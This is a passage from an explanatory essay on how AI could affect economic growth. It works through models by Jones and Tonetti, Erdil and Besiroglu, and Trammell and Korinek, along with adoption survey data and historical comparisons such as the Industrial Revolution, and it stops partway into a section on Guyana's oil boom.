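The formula uses a share of spending, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu count tasks. The two shares are equal in their model because each task starts with the same inputs, but they differ in a real economy because tasks that machines already do cheaply take up little spending. Using an AI model to classify tasks, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines performed about 81% of the tasks in US private business by 2023, while capital received 42% of the income. A forecast that AI will soon do 90% of all tasks could therefore describe a fairly small increase over what machines already do. To use that forecast in the formula, one would need to know how much people now spend on the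 tasks that AI would newly take over.

Software's share of spending is small partly because software is already abundant, so the 2% in the software example is what remains to be gained from having more of it. That figure is a poor guide to the gain from AI that does the work of lawyers, engineers and drivers. The hundredfold gain, however, depends on AI taking over activities that absorb 90% of today's spending, and on nearly everyone finding equally useful work in the remaining activities.

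Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement over AI's effect on growth to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), an optimist, wrote *Weak links and limits to economic growth* after hearing Charles Jones speak, and expects much faster growth than Jones does. The essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that bottlenecks affect the timing of the gains as much as their size, because large gains cannot come until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that hold output back.

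### A burst of research that fades

AI could also raise output by speeding up research, but a one-time improvement in research would produce only another level effect if discoveries get harder to make as technology advances. Speeding up research still looks like the most promising way to raise growth permanently, because research produces new technology.

How much harder they get depends on the returns to research, r. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the United States, so 1% more research effort eventually leaves technology 0.32% higher. Put the other way round, each 1% rise in TFP makes further progress about 3.1% harder (1 divided by 0.32). A simple equation with this property is

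TFP growth = q × R ÷ A^(1/r)

where R is research effort, q is the productivity of research, and A is TFP as before. If TFP grows 1% a year, the divisor grows 3.1% a year, and research effort has to grow just as fast to stop progress from slowing down. The baseline path assumes that it does.

Now suppose AI makes research ten times as productive overnight and then stops improving. TFP growth jumps from 1% to 10%. As TFP pulls ahead of its baseline path, though, researchers run into difficulties that they would otherwise have met decades later. With m again standing for the TFP multiple, growth at any time is

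TFP growth = 10% ÷ m^(1/r)

Growth returns to 1% when m^(1/r) reaches 10, which happens when m = 10^0.32, or about 2.1. So a tenfold improvement in research eventually gives the world a little more than twice the technology it would otherwise have had.

To find how quickly the boost fades, let x stand for m^(1/r), the extra difficulty that researchers face compared with the baseline. It grows at 1/r times the excess growth of TFP, which is 10%/x − 1%. Multiplying by x gives its increase per year, (1%/r) × (10 − x). In other words, x closes about 3.1% of its remaining distance to 10 each year. Starting from 1, it follows

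x = 10 − 9 × e^(−0.031t)

where t is the number of years since the improvement and e is about 2.718. Dividing 10% by x gives the growth rate.

| Years since the improvement | TFP growth per year | TFP multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 4.9% | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.48 |
| 20 | 1.9% | 1.69 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 1.95 |
| Long run | 1% | 2.09 |

The growth rate halves within four years, with most of the eventual gain still to come. After twenty years, TFP is growing less than twice as fast as it would have without AI.

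Benjamin Jones expects early gains to exceed later ones for much the same reason. Progress can make further progress harder, by using up the easiest discoveries, or easier, by making new discoveries possible. Growth would stay at the higher rate only if past progress made further progress much easier. Jones cites evidence that it doesn't help enough, both for the economy as a whole and for Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

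The AI in this example is transformative by his definition, since progress on the first day is ten times as fast as before. But TFP rises about 9.2% over the first full year, so the same test applied to annual figures would put the AI just below the threshold.

AI would fall much further short of a tenfold growth rate if researchers often duplicate each other's work. Suppose AI acts like ten times as many researchers, but having ten times as many speeds up discovery only about 3.2 times, the square root of ten. TFP growth then starts at 3.2% instead of 10%. With r still at 0.32, it also fades more slowly, so in the long run TFP still reaches 2.1 times its baseline. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, the effect of automating research alone also depends on how well many machines can do research in parallel.

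Output rises more than TFP because capital adjusts here too. Raising 2.09 to the power of 1.5 gives 3.0, so output ends up about three times as high as on its baseline path.

The gain is larger if people also spend a constant share of their higher income on research, because extra output then pays for extra research, which raises TFP and output further. On the generous assumption that 1% more spending buys 1% more research, each 1% of extra output eventually raises TFP by 0.32% and output by another 0.48%. Each round is therefore about half the size of the one before, and the process eventually ends, with TFP at about 4.1 times its baseline and output at about 8.4 times. If each 1% of extra output led to another 1% or more, the rounds would not shrink, and growth would not return to its old rate.

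Benjamin Jones also argues that accelerations well short of tenfold would matter enormously if they lasted. In his example, 150 years of growth at 2.6% a year instead of 1.8% would raise living standards to about 50 times today's level. A one-time 44% increase in research productivity would initially raise TFP growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, but with r at 0.32 the boost to growth would fade, leaving TFP only about 12% above its baseline. To sustain 2.6% growth for 150 years, research effort, adjusted for its productivity, would have to grow 8.1% a year throughout, instead of 5.6%.

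## When would AI raise the growth rate for good?

AI could raise the growth rate for good if it led to machines that do everything workers do, because output would then grow with the stock of machines, and that output would include new machines.

### Machines that build machines

In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, the growth rate stays constant as long as people reinvest the same share of output and machines copy themselves at the same speed. If engineers keep improving the machines, the growth rate rises. For example, the stock of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

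People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and saving less could slow the acceleration in growth. But Trammell and Korinek show that saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people also become far less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

Land is a harder obstacle to remove. Trammell and Korinek use "land" to mean all the natural resources that people can't produce more of. The share of income that goes to inputs people can accumulate, *a*, is about 33% today, and all of it goes to capital. If machines replace workers completely, land is the only fixed input left. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so *a* rises to about 95%.

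In the long run, the stock of machines grows as fast as output. Output growth g is therefore TFP growth, g_A, plus a times g itself:

g = g_A + a × g, so g = g_A / (1 − a)

If TFP grows 1% a year, output grows about 1.5% a year when a is 33% and 20% a year when a is 95%. The difference comes from the rounds of saving described in the previous section. Each round adds a fraction a of what the round before it added, so the total gain is about 1.5 times the original when a is 33% and 20 times when a is 95%.

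That is more than a tenfold rise, but growth is still below the 30% threshold. Growth would reach 30% if land's share of income were about 3.3%, but only 10% if it were 10%. Trammell and Korinek also assume that this share stays the same however many machines there are. If economising on land is harder than they assume, land's share will rise as machines multiply, and growth will slow.

The formula also gives only the growth rate that the economy approaches, which it can do very slowly. Suppose machines have replaced all workers, but a dollar of capital still produces as much as it does now. With the saving rate, depreciation rate and capital stock that Jones and Tonetti assume for the United States, capital at first grows about 3% a year, and output growth takes more than eighty years to reach 10%.

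A gradual start like this is possible because full automation doesn't need a sudden breakthrough. If machines can be built to do all human work, however expensive they are, rising wages will eventually make them cheaper than people. Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of rapid growth will probably come at some point, whether or not there is any sign of it in current data.

Growth would start much faster if machine workers were cheap from the beginning. Erdil and Besiroglu work out how cheap they would have to be for output to grow 30% a year with no technical progress at all. In their model, people divide their investment between ordinary capital and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% if

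c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI system that does as much work as one person, and s is the share of output that people save. Combining 2023 chip prices with a best guess of how much computation the human brain does, Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000. The economy then passes the test if people save about 20% of output, roughly what Western countries have saved in the past.

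The result is sensitive to that price. In their model, growth is proportional to the saving rate and to c^(−0.7), so at a cost of $50,000 per worker the same 20% saving rate gives growth of about 13%, before subtracting wear. The $15,000 figure also assumes software as efficient as the brain and covers only computing and electricity, though many jobs would need a robot as well. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth falls only slightly if machines arrive a few years after they are paid for.

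### Growth that keeps accelerating

With TFP growth fixed at zero or 1%, automation leads to a high but steady growth rate. But a richer economy can also pay for more research. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth then keeps accelerating if

r + a > 1

where r is the returns to research, about 0.32 for the United States, and a is the exponent on capital in the production formula.

AI would raise the growth rate for good once the rounds of reinvestment stopped shrinking. Suppose output rises by 1%, and people spend constant shares of it on new capital and on research. The extra capital eventually raises output by *a* percent and the extra research raises it by *r* percent, so the next round is *a* + *r* times the size of the first. Today the sum is about 0.33 + 0.32 = 0.65, so the rounds shrink. With full automation and a 5% land share, it would be 0.95 + 0.32 = 1.27, and the rounds would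 grow. Since *a* only has to exceed 0.68, land and other fixed inputs could receive almost a third of all income without preventing the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the underlying theory deserves some trust because it fits the past. For most of history, more output meant more food and therefore more people, so economies could accumulate labour as well as capital, and growth sped up over the very long run. Growth stopped accelerating once richer families stopped having more children. They concede that accounts of history that treat institutions as the main cause of growth give less reason to expect a larger workforce to speed it up.

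Automating research but not production would have a much weaker permanent effect. Workers would remain essential for making goods, so a would stay at a third. In Trammell and Korinek's version, long-run growth per person rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows 1% a year, that is a rise from 0.33% to 0.5%, and if the population is constant, there is no long-run growth either way. But they expect a burst of faster growth first. They estimate that with AI software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

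### The tasks that machines do last

Full automation is a strong assumption, and Jones and Tonetti ask what happens before the economy reaches it, keeping the severe bottlenecks described earlier (ρ is about −2.3). For each task, a firm can use either people or machines and picks whichever is cheaper.

Firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself gains them nothing. They gain later, as machines improve faster than people do. Higher output then funds more research, which improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. The same loop drives the acceleration in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, but here the tasks still done by people slow it down.

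Jones and Tonetti fit the model to US history. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge when machines took over each one. Its answers imply that machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% by 2023. Combining these answers with data on incomes and productivity, they infer that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the United States would have lost 87% of its TFP growth since then.

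These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgment. If tasks moved to machines half as fast as it reported, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The 87% is also uncertain, since it falls to 57% if bottlenecks are more severe than Jones and Tonetti assume.

The model has three possible endings. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. If people must always do some fixed share of tasks, growth eventually slows, as in the previous section. In the intermediate case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and the outcome depends on the strength of the loop, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It plays the part that r + a played above: each 1% of extra output eventually leads to another Φ percent per person. If Φ is below 1, and n is population growth, long-run growth per person is

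g = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

Jones and Tonetti's main calibration gives Φ = 0.95. With population growth of 1%, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, almost ten times the present rate. But a value of 0.90 would give 9%, 0.97 would give 32%, and anything above 1 would give an explosion. Historical data can't determine Φ that precisely. Jones and Tonetti set it above 1 in the January 2026 version of their paper and had revised it to just below 1 by March.

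In the main calibration, the three endings are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, and growth stays only slightly above today's 2% for most of that time. Jones and Tonetti also try a far more extreme case, in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Φ is then 2.06, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a simple equation with the same feedback and starting growth rate but no separate tasks, income would become infinite in 23 years. The full model takes about 40 years because income can't explode until machines take over the last bottlenecks.

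### How fast could automation spread?

Coey objects that hardly anything in this model is specific to AI. In the model, research improves the machines for all tasks together, whereas real firms would have good reason to aim it at the bottlenecks. There is only one stock of ideas, so better AI cannot speed up AI research in particular. Workers and machines never do a task jointly, which rules out AI that makes people more productive at the work only they can do. Coey also doubts that data from the past several decades can capture what people have learned about AI in the last few years.

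Coey was writing about the January version. The March version partly addresses the complaint about old data by adding the computer-industry case, but it keeps the single stock of ideas. This simplification matters because the returns to research vary widely between fields. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that r is about 5 for computer chips, assuming chipmakers don't benefit from discoveries made elsewhere, and above 1 for AI software. In a field with r above 1, research done by machines can keep accelerating even if the rest of the economy doesn't change.

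Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a model around these differences in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes researchers in the others more productive. Two feedback loops work against diminishing returns, because discoveries help produce further discoveries across sectors and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if machines take over tasks fast enough.

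The task formula from the previous section, with Jones and Tonetti's ρ, gives a rough idea of how fast automation would have to be. For output to grow 30% a year through automation alone, the share of tasks left to people would have to shrink by about 17% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it has been shrinking by 1.7% a year in US private business and 4% in the computer industry. The economy would also need enough machines to do the newly automated tasks. Trammell and Korinek point out that if automation outruns the supply of machines, automating more tasks adds nothing, and growth depends on how quickly machines can copy themselves.

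The blog Bayesian Investor expects a break of about this size. On this view, machines used to take over tasks one at a time because each machine could do only one thing, but AI now learns skills that carry over between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would barely show the change. The blog expects robots to match people at general labour by about 2030. The remaining bottlenecks would then mostly be things like energy, and the severity of bottlenecks in human labour would no longer matter.

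Much of this disagreement is about whether the order and pace of past automation are a good guide to the effects of general-purpose AI. So far the economic data support Jones and Tonetti. Trammell and Korinek extended an earlier set of tests to 2025 and found that growth was not rising and that capital was still not a good substitute for labour. But they add that if the acceleration begins in research, economic statistics would give very little warning of it.

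Measurements inside AI research could show it earlier. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They trace each loop by which better algorithms lead to further improvements, multiply the strengths of the links in each loop, and add the results. Progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because improvements might get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

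On their rough calibration, the total exceeds 1 if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that this figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived and is rising. This is compatible with Davidson and colleagues' six-year explosion, because that simulation starts with software research already fully automated. Even if the figure passed 15%, AI might improve mainly at AI research and much less at work in the rest of the economy. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could also end the acceleration after a spurt.

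Research may not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, either. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the usual models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Without this implausible assumption, the models would probably still predict a technological explosion, but a later one. Trammell and Korinek consider a harsher case, in which experiments must be run one after another and no number of researchers can push the rate of progress past a fixed ceiling. In that case, automating research brings growth closer to the ceiling but can't raise it above.

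Competition could also hold growth back. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that profit from an invention only until a rival replaces it. AI makes ambitious inventions easier, but it also helps rivals replace them. Past a certain level of automation, firms turn to small, safe improvements, and in some of the simulations knowledge then grows more slowly.

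### The limit on every growth rate

None of these growth rates could last forever. Trammell and Korinek note that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it. If energy use rose in step with output, the economy could grow about 5,000-fold before it used energy as fast as sunlight supplies it. A tenfold improvement in energy efficiency would allow 50,000-fold growth. Trammell and Korinek don't expect minerals to be a tighter limit, since even rare-earth metals are spread thinly throughout the Earth's crust, and people can extract them with enough energy.

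| Growth per year | Years to grow 5,000-fold | Years to grow 50,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 430 | 546 |
| 4% | 217 | 276 |
| 20% | 47 | 59 |
| 30% | 32 | 41 |

At 30% a year, the tenfold gain in efficiency would sustain growth for only nine more years. New technology could keep increasing the output from natural resources after that, and in Trammell and Korinek's analysis growth would then depend on how quickly that technology improves. With r below 1, growth would eventually slow down, even if production and research were both fully automated. If the number of technologies to discover is finite, growth would stop.

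So every growth effect is eventually a level effect, though possibly an enormous one. An economy that grew 30% a year until it reached the 5,000-fold limit would then be about 2,600 times as large as on its baseline path. Even that gap might close, because a baseline economy growing 2% a year would reach the same limit about four centuries later.

The remaining distinction is how long the higher rate lasts. The one-time improvement in research described in the previous section raised TFP growth tenfold, but that growth rate halved within four years. In an economy where machines do all the work, land earns 5% of income, and technology never improves, growth also fades, so in theory this economy too gets only a level effect. But if its stock of machines starts out growing 30% a year and nothing wears out, the stock has to become about a million times larger before its growth rate halves, which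 takes about 70 years. The economy would reach the 5,000-fold limit after about 40 years, when the stock would still be growing 19% a year.

For practical purposes, that economy has a growth effect over any period that a government or an investor plans for. In Jones and Tonetti's main calibration, by contrast, the 19% growth rate is a growth effect in theory, but hardly anyone would notice it for most of the next 75 years. No AI can meet a definition that requires it to raise growth permanently, so a usable definition has to say how many years the higher rate must last and by when it must begin.

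## How quickly must a one-time gain arrive to pass a growth-rate threshold?

A one-time gain in output produces explosive growth only if it arrives fast enough, and larger gains can take longer. At a steady pace, a doubling of output relative to the baseline path passes the 30% threshold if it takes less than about three years. A tenfold gain must arrive within just under ten years, and a hundredfold gain within just under twenty.

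These limits come from a short calculation. Suppose AI raises the output multiple from 1 to M over T years, by the same percentage each year. The multiple must then grow by a factor of M^(1/T) a year, because T of these factors multiplied together make M. The baseline path meanwhile grows by a factor of 1 + b, where b is baseline growth. Annual output growth is therefore

(1 + b) × M^(1/T) − 1

With b at 3%, roughly the world's average since 1900, growth is:

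| Time taken | Twofold gain | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 45.7% | 225.7% | 930.0% |
| 5 years | 18.3% | 63.2% | 158.7% |
| 10 years | 10.4% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| 20 years | 6.6% | 15.6% | 29.7% |
| 50 years | 4.4% | 7.9% | 12.9% |

A doubling of output over two years easily passes the 30% threshold, while a hundredfold gain over fifty years falls far short, even though the total gain is fifty times as large. A tenfold gain over ten years falls just short, but would pass if baseline growth were 3.3% instead of 3%.

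A gain that multiplies output by M can take at most about 4.3 × ln M years and still pass, so each further factor of ten allows about ten more years. Even a gain that arrives within a single year has to be at least 26%, since 1.03 × 1.26 is about 1.3. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), produced for the AI company Anthropic's research institute, US GDP is 32% above its no-AI path by 2030. That gain would pass if it all came in one year, but it builds up over several, and growth reaches only 15%.

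### Gains that arrive unevenly

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join. Suppose the logarithm of the output multiple follows the standard S-curve, and let a be the share of the total logarithmic gain that has arrived so far. Each year a rises by κ × a × (1 − a), where κ sets the speed. The rise is fastest when a is one half, so excess growth peaks at κ × ln M ÷ 4. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes T = 2 × ln 9 ÷ κ years, or about 4.4 ÷ κ. Putting the two together gives

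peak excess growth = ln 3 × ln M ÷ T ≈ 1.1 × ln M ÷ T

T is now the time taken by only the middle four fifths of the gain. Covering those four fifths at a steady pace in the same time would take excess growth of 0.8 × ln M ÷ T, and the S-curve's peak is about 37% higher than that. The difference is enough to change whether a gain passes the threshold in close cases. A tenfold gain with a T of ten years reaches about 32% growth in its best year and stays above 30% for roughly two and a half years. A hundredfold gain with a T of fifty years peaks at only 14%.

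The close cases also depend on whether output or its logarithm follows the S-curve. If output itself rises in step with adoption, growth peaks earlier and lower, at about 29% for the same tenfold gain.

Bottlenecks can concentrate growth near the end instead. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the last tasks to be automated are worth the most, because they are what still limits output. Suppose machines take over 2% of tasks each year for fifty years and do each one 100 times as productively as people, with ρ at −1 and people free to move to the remaining tasks. Growth starts at about 7% a year and reaches 32%, 37% and 43% in the last three years. A hundredfold gain over fifty years can therefore pass a 30% threshold, though only near the end.

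Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if full automation is possible, it is hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth. But their argument relies on machines learning to do the hardest tasks on schedule. If the share of automated tasks instead follows an S-curve that takes fifty years to go from 10% to 90%, the slow automation of the last tasks offsets the late surge in growth, which peaks at about 13%.

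### How long could the gains take?

Erdil and Besiroglu concede that "long delays are indeed possible". They find it especially plausible that delays could arise because some tasks, such as general-purpose robotics, need vastly more computing power, data and research than others. If such delays spread a 10,000-fold rise in world output evenly over 80 years, growth would be only about 12% a year.

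They consider 80 years implausible, though. The largest gap they find credible between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation is a ten-billion-fold increase in the computing power used to train it, and they expect more chips, better chips and better software to close that gap fairly quickly. They think the transition would take about 30 to 40 years at the slowest. Even then, growth could stay below the threshold throughout, since a hundredfold gain spread evenly over 30 years means growth of 20% a year.

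They also allow slightly too much time in their estimate based on physical limits. Built-up land covers about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable area, so they estimate that output could rise roughly a hundredfold before land ran out, and that this would allow explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less. But a steady hundredfold rise over 20 years is 26% a year, which is below the threshold. The maximum is closer to 17 years.

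Past workplace technologies spread over decades. Arnon (2025) reports in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* that 40–50% of workers use a major new technology by the end of its first decade, after which adoption slows sharply. He finds generative AI somewhat ahead of that pace. In his projection, AI's boost to productivity growth peaks in 2032, but only about 40% of the gain he expects by 2075 has arrived by 2035. Because so much of the gain arrives late, T is longer than the early years would suggest.

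Recent surveys give a rough idea of how quickly businesses are adopting AI. The share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If adoption continues along an S-curve until every business uses AI, going from 10% to 90% would take about nine years at that pace. In the European Union, the share of businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose by 6.5 percentage points in a year to 20% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times's *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. That one-year rise also implies about nine years, but the average pace since 2021 implies sixteen.

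If the gains from AI arrived over nine years, output would have to end up at more than six times its baseline for growth to pass 30%. So the speed of adoption doesn't by itself rule out explosive growth if the gains are very large.

The nine-year figure is fragile because it assumes that all businesses will eventually adopt AI and extrapolates from less than a year of noisy data. The series is short because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. He also shows that adoption rose faster among companies with at least 250 employees, from about 30% in February 2026 to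 41% in October.

Company size explains much of the disagreement between surveys. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three measures from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Large firms are a minority of firms, but they employ most workers and adopt AI more, so counting firms makes AI look less widespread than counting workers does.

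### Adoption without much output

None of these surveys measures output, and the gains from AI appear to lag well behind its use. Only 12% of workers in Allen's data used generative AI daily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year.

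*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds that this evidence fits two opposite views. Either AI is spreading through the economy slowly, or firms are in the early, costly part of a "productivity J-curve", when they must reorganise and invest before a new technology makes them more productive. Electricity, for example, took decades to raise productivity measurably.

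Gains could also arrive faster than adoption did. A firm that already pays for an AI service can get a better model without adopting anything new, so once most firms have AI, a jump in its abilities could reach all of them within months. Factories, by contrast, had to install each improvement in electric motors. Firms using AI would still need to reorganise their work around a better model, however.

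Differences between countries matter too, because the 30% threshold applies to growth in world output. The Decoder reports that the gap between countries in Anthropic's usage data is widening, with the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounting for 48% of use, adjusted for population, up from 45% in the previous report. But a gain concentrated in one large economy can pass the threshold. If every country grew at 3% a year, and one that produces a quarter of world output also achieved a tenfold gain over five years, world growth would be 18% in the first year, 24% in the second and just above 30% in the third.

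### The cost of speed

The formulas so far treat the size of a gain and its speed as independent. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this, since a faster transition can push more people out of work for good. In its model, AI eventually takes over 35% of the work people do, and adoption follows the same S-curve as above. Only the speed varies, with adoption taking either 14.6 or 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90%.

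Displaced workers have to retrain, but instructors and places are limited. Without a queue, retraining and finding a job takes about nine and a half months on average. Levy Yeyati set the limit on how many people can complete this process at 2.6% of the workforce a year, to match the peak rate of displacement on the slower path. On the faster path, displacement peaks at almost 9% a year. The queue grows, wages fall in the jobs that retrained workers move into, and more people give up and turn to disability benefits or early retirement. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% on the slower path to 26% on the faster one. With half the retraining capacity, it rises from 24% to 45%.

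Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains sooner, so Levy Yeyati calculates how large they must be to make up for these losses. Labour productivity has to rise by 12% for the faster path to produce more output than the slower one, or by 7.2% if the calculation also assigns some value to the time of people who stop working. The highest of the outside estimates he uses for comparison is 9.4%, which is above 7.2% but below 12%.

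Firms may still choose the faster path because a firm that adopts AI doesn't pay for the longer queue it creates. At the peak, each displaced worker lengthens the queue for the others, costing them about 1.3 years of average earnings.

Gains of this size are far too small for explosive growth. If output rose 12% along the faster path, growth would peak at about 6%. For growth to pass 30%, output would have to reach about 2.6 times its baseline on the faster path and about 22 times on the slower one. Levy Yeyati doesn't model gains that large, and they might fund much more retraining.

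His results depend most on two inputs that nobody has measured well: the capacity of the retraining system, which he assumes rather than estimates, and the share of work AI eventually takes over. The 7.2% figure falls to 3.8% if AI takes over a quarter of all work and rises to 9.9% if it takes over 45%. But if he is right about the mechanism, the faster path permanently removes almost 6% more of the original workforce than the slower one does. Faster adoption of the same AI could then bring growth closer to a rate threshold while leaving the economy with less output in the end.

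## Which past economic changes would each kind of threshold have caught?

A growth threshold of 30% a year would have caught Guyana's oil boom but missed the Industrial Revolution, which is the event most definitions compare transformative AI to. A threshold of a tenfold rise in the growth rate fits the Industrial Revolution better, but only if the right earlier period is chosen for comparison. Output-level thresholds can detect slow transformations as well as fast ones, but they may do so generations late, and the result depends on a baseline that nobody can observe.

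### The Industrial Revolution

Benjamin Jones puts growth after the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 20 times the rate before 1700. If the later rate is 2% a year, as it has been for US income per person, the earlier rate was 0.1–0.2%. Nobody was measuring GDP at the time, so economic historians have had to reconstruct the earlier rate, and they disagree about it.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English TFP from 1250 to 1870. They rely mainly on real wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period. Since the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the last, and wages fall as the population grows:

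ln W = constant + ln A − α × ln L

where W is the real wage, L the number of workers, A is TFP, and α sets how steeply wages fall. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity can hardly have grown in between. Later in the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which is only possible if A rises.

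Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that total factor productivity in England did not grow before 1600, grew 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The last rate, reached at the height of the Industrial Revolution, is about half a percent a year.

Whether that passes a relative threshold depends on the comparison period:

| Earlier period | TFP growth per decade | 1810–60 growth as a multiple of it | TFP in 1860 relative to the earlier trend |
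|---|---|---|---|
| 1250–1590 | 0% | No finite number | 1.9 |
| 1600–1800 | 2% | 2.5 | 1.16 |
| 1250–1800 | 0.7% | About 7 | 1.23 |

If the starting rate is zero, any growth passes a tenfold test, so England would have passed soon after 1600, long before the steam engine. Growth in 1810–60 fails even the threshold of three to five times that Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed when compared with the two centuries before 1800. It passes their threshold, but not a tenfold one, when compared with the whole period since 1250. The level of TFP had not doubled by 1860 on any of these comparisons.

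Other reconstructions would change the table. In Gregory Clark's series, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Robert Allen estimates a rise of 162% for farming alone. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, who estimate British GDP per person directly, find slow but steady growth from 1270 onwards. These disagreements affect a ratio of growth rates more than a level threshold, because the earlier rate is so close to zero. Growth of 2% a year is ten times 0.2% but forty times 0.05%, and historians cannot determine from medieval sources which of these earlier rates is right.

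TFP may also be the wrong thing to measure. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output to the falling importance of land. Steam power let people get energy without using land, so the fixed supply of land limited output less as the population grew. If Bouscasse and colleagues had ignored this change, they would have found a much larger jump in productivity around 1810. AI that replaced workers would likewise make output less dependent on a scarce input, so a threshold for TFP growth could miss very fast growth that came from accumulating machines.

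Which kind of threshold an economy passes first depends on how gradually growth picks up. Suppose growth rises tenfold, from 0.2% to 2% a year. If the rise is immediate, the economy passes a tenfold rate threshold right away, but its output takes 62 years to reach three times its baseline (the level it would have had if growth had stayed at 0.2%) and 129 years to reach ten times. If growth instead climbs steadily over a century, output is about 2.4 times its baseline when growth reaches 2%, and it passes three times baseline twelve years later.

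Trammell and Korinek point out that countries industrialised at different times, so the actual acceleration was closer to the gradual case. A test for a tenfold rise in world growth would have given little early warning, because by the time growth had risen that far, people in the first industrial countries had been living with the change for generations.

### Two per cent a year for 150 years

Charles Jones notes that US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. That adds up to nearly a 20-fold rise. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during those years without pushing long-run growth anywhere near a rate threshold. Jones also points out that we each have 100 million times more transistors on our desktop computer than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive.

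Whether a level threshold would have caught electricity or computers depends on the baseline. If the baseline extends the past trend, the ratio of actual to baseline output is about 1, because US output has stayed close to that trend throughout. The trend already includes the effects of both technologies, so measuring what either one added requires estimating the path of output without it.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that continued automation accounts for 87% of US TFP growth since 1950. With TFP growing 1.2% a year, that means automation had made TFP about 2.1 times as high by 2023 as it would have been without it. Once capital adjusts, by the rule given earlier, output is about three times as high. With their lower figure of 57%, the output multiple is about 2.1. So automation may have passed a level threshold of 3 during decades when growth showed no sign of accelerating.

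The same thing could happen with AI. If growth would otherwise have slowed to 1% a year and AI keeps it at 2%, output after about 112 years will be three times what it would have been without AI, but anyone who compares it with the old 2% trend will conclude that AI had no effect.

### Oil, war and plague

Guyana began producing oil at the end of 2019. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) reports that its real GDP grew by an average of 47% a year from 2022 to 2024, the fastest in the world. Output more than tripled in those three years, and by the usual standard this growth was explosive.

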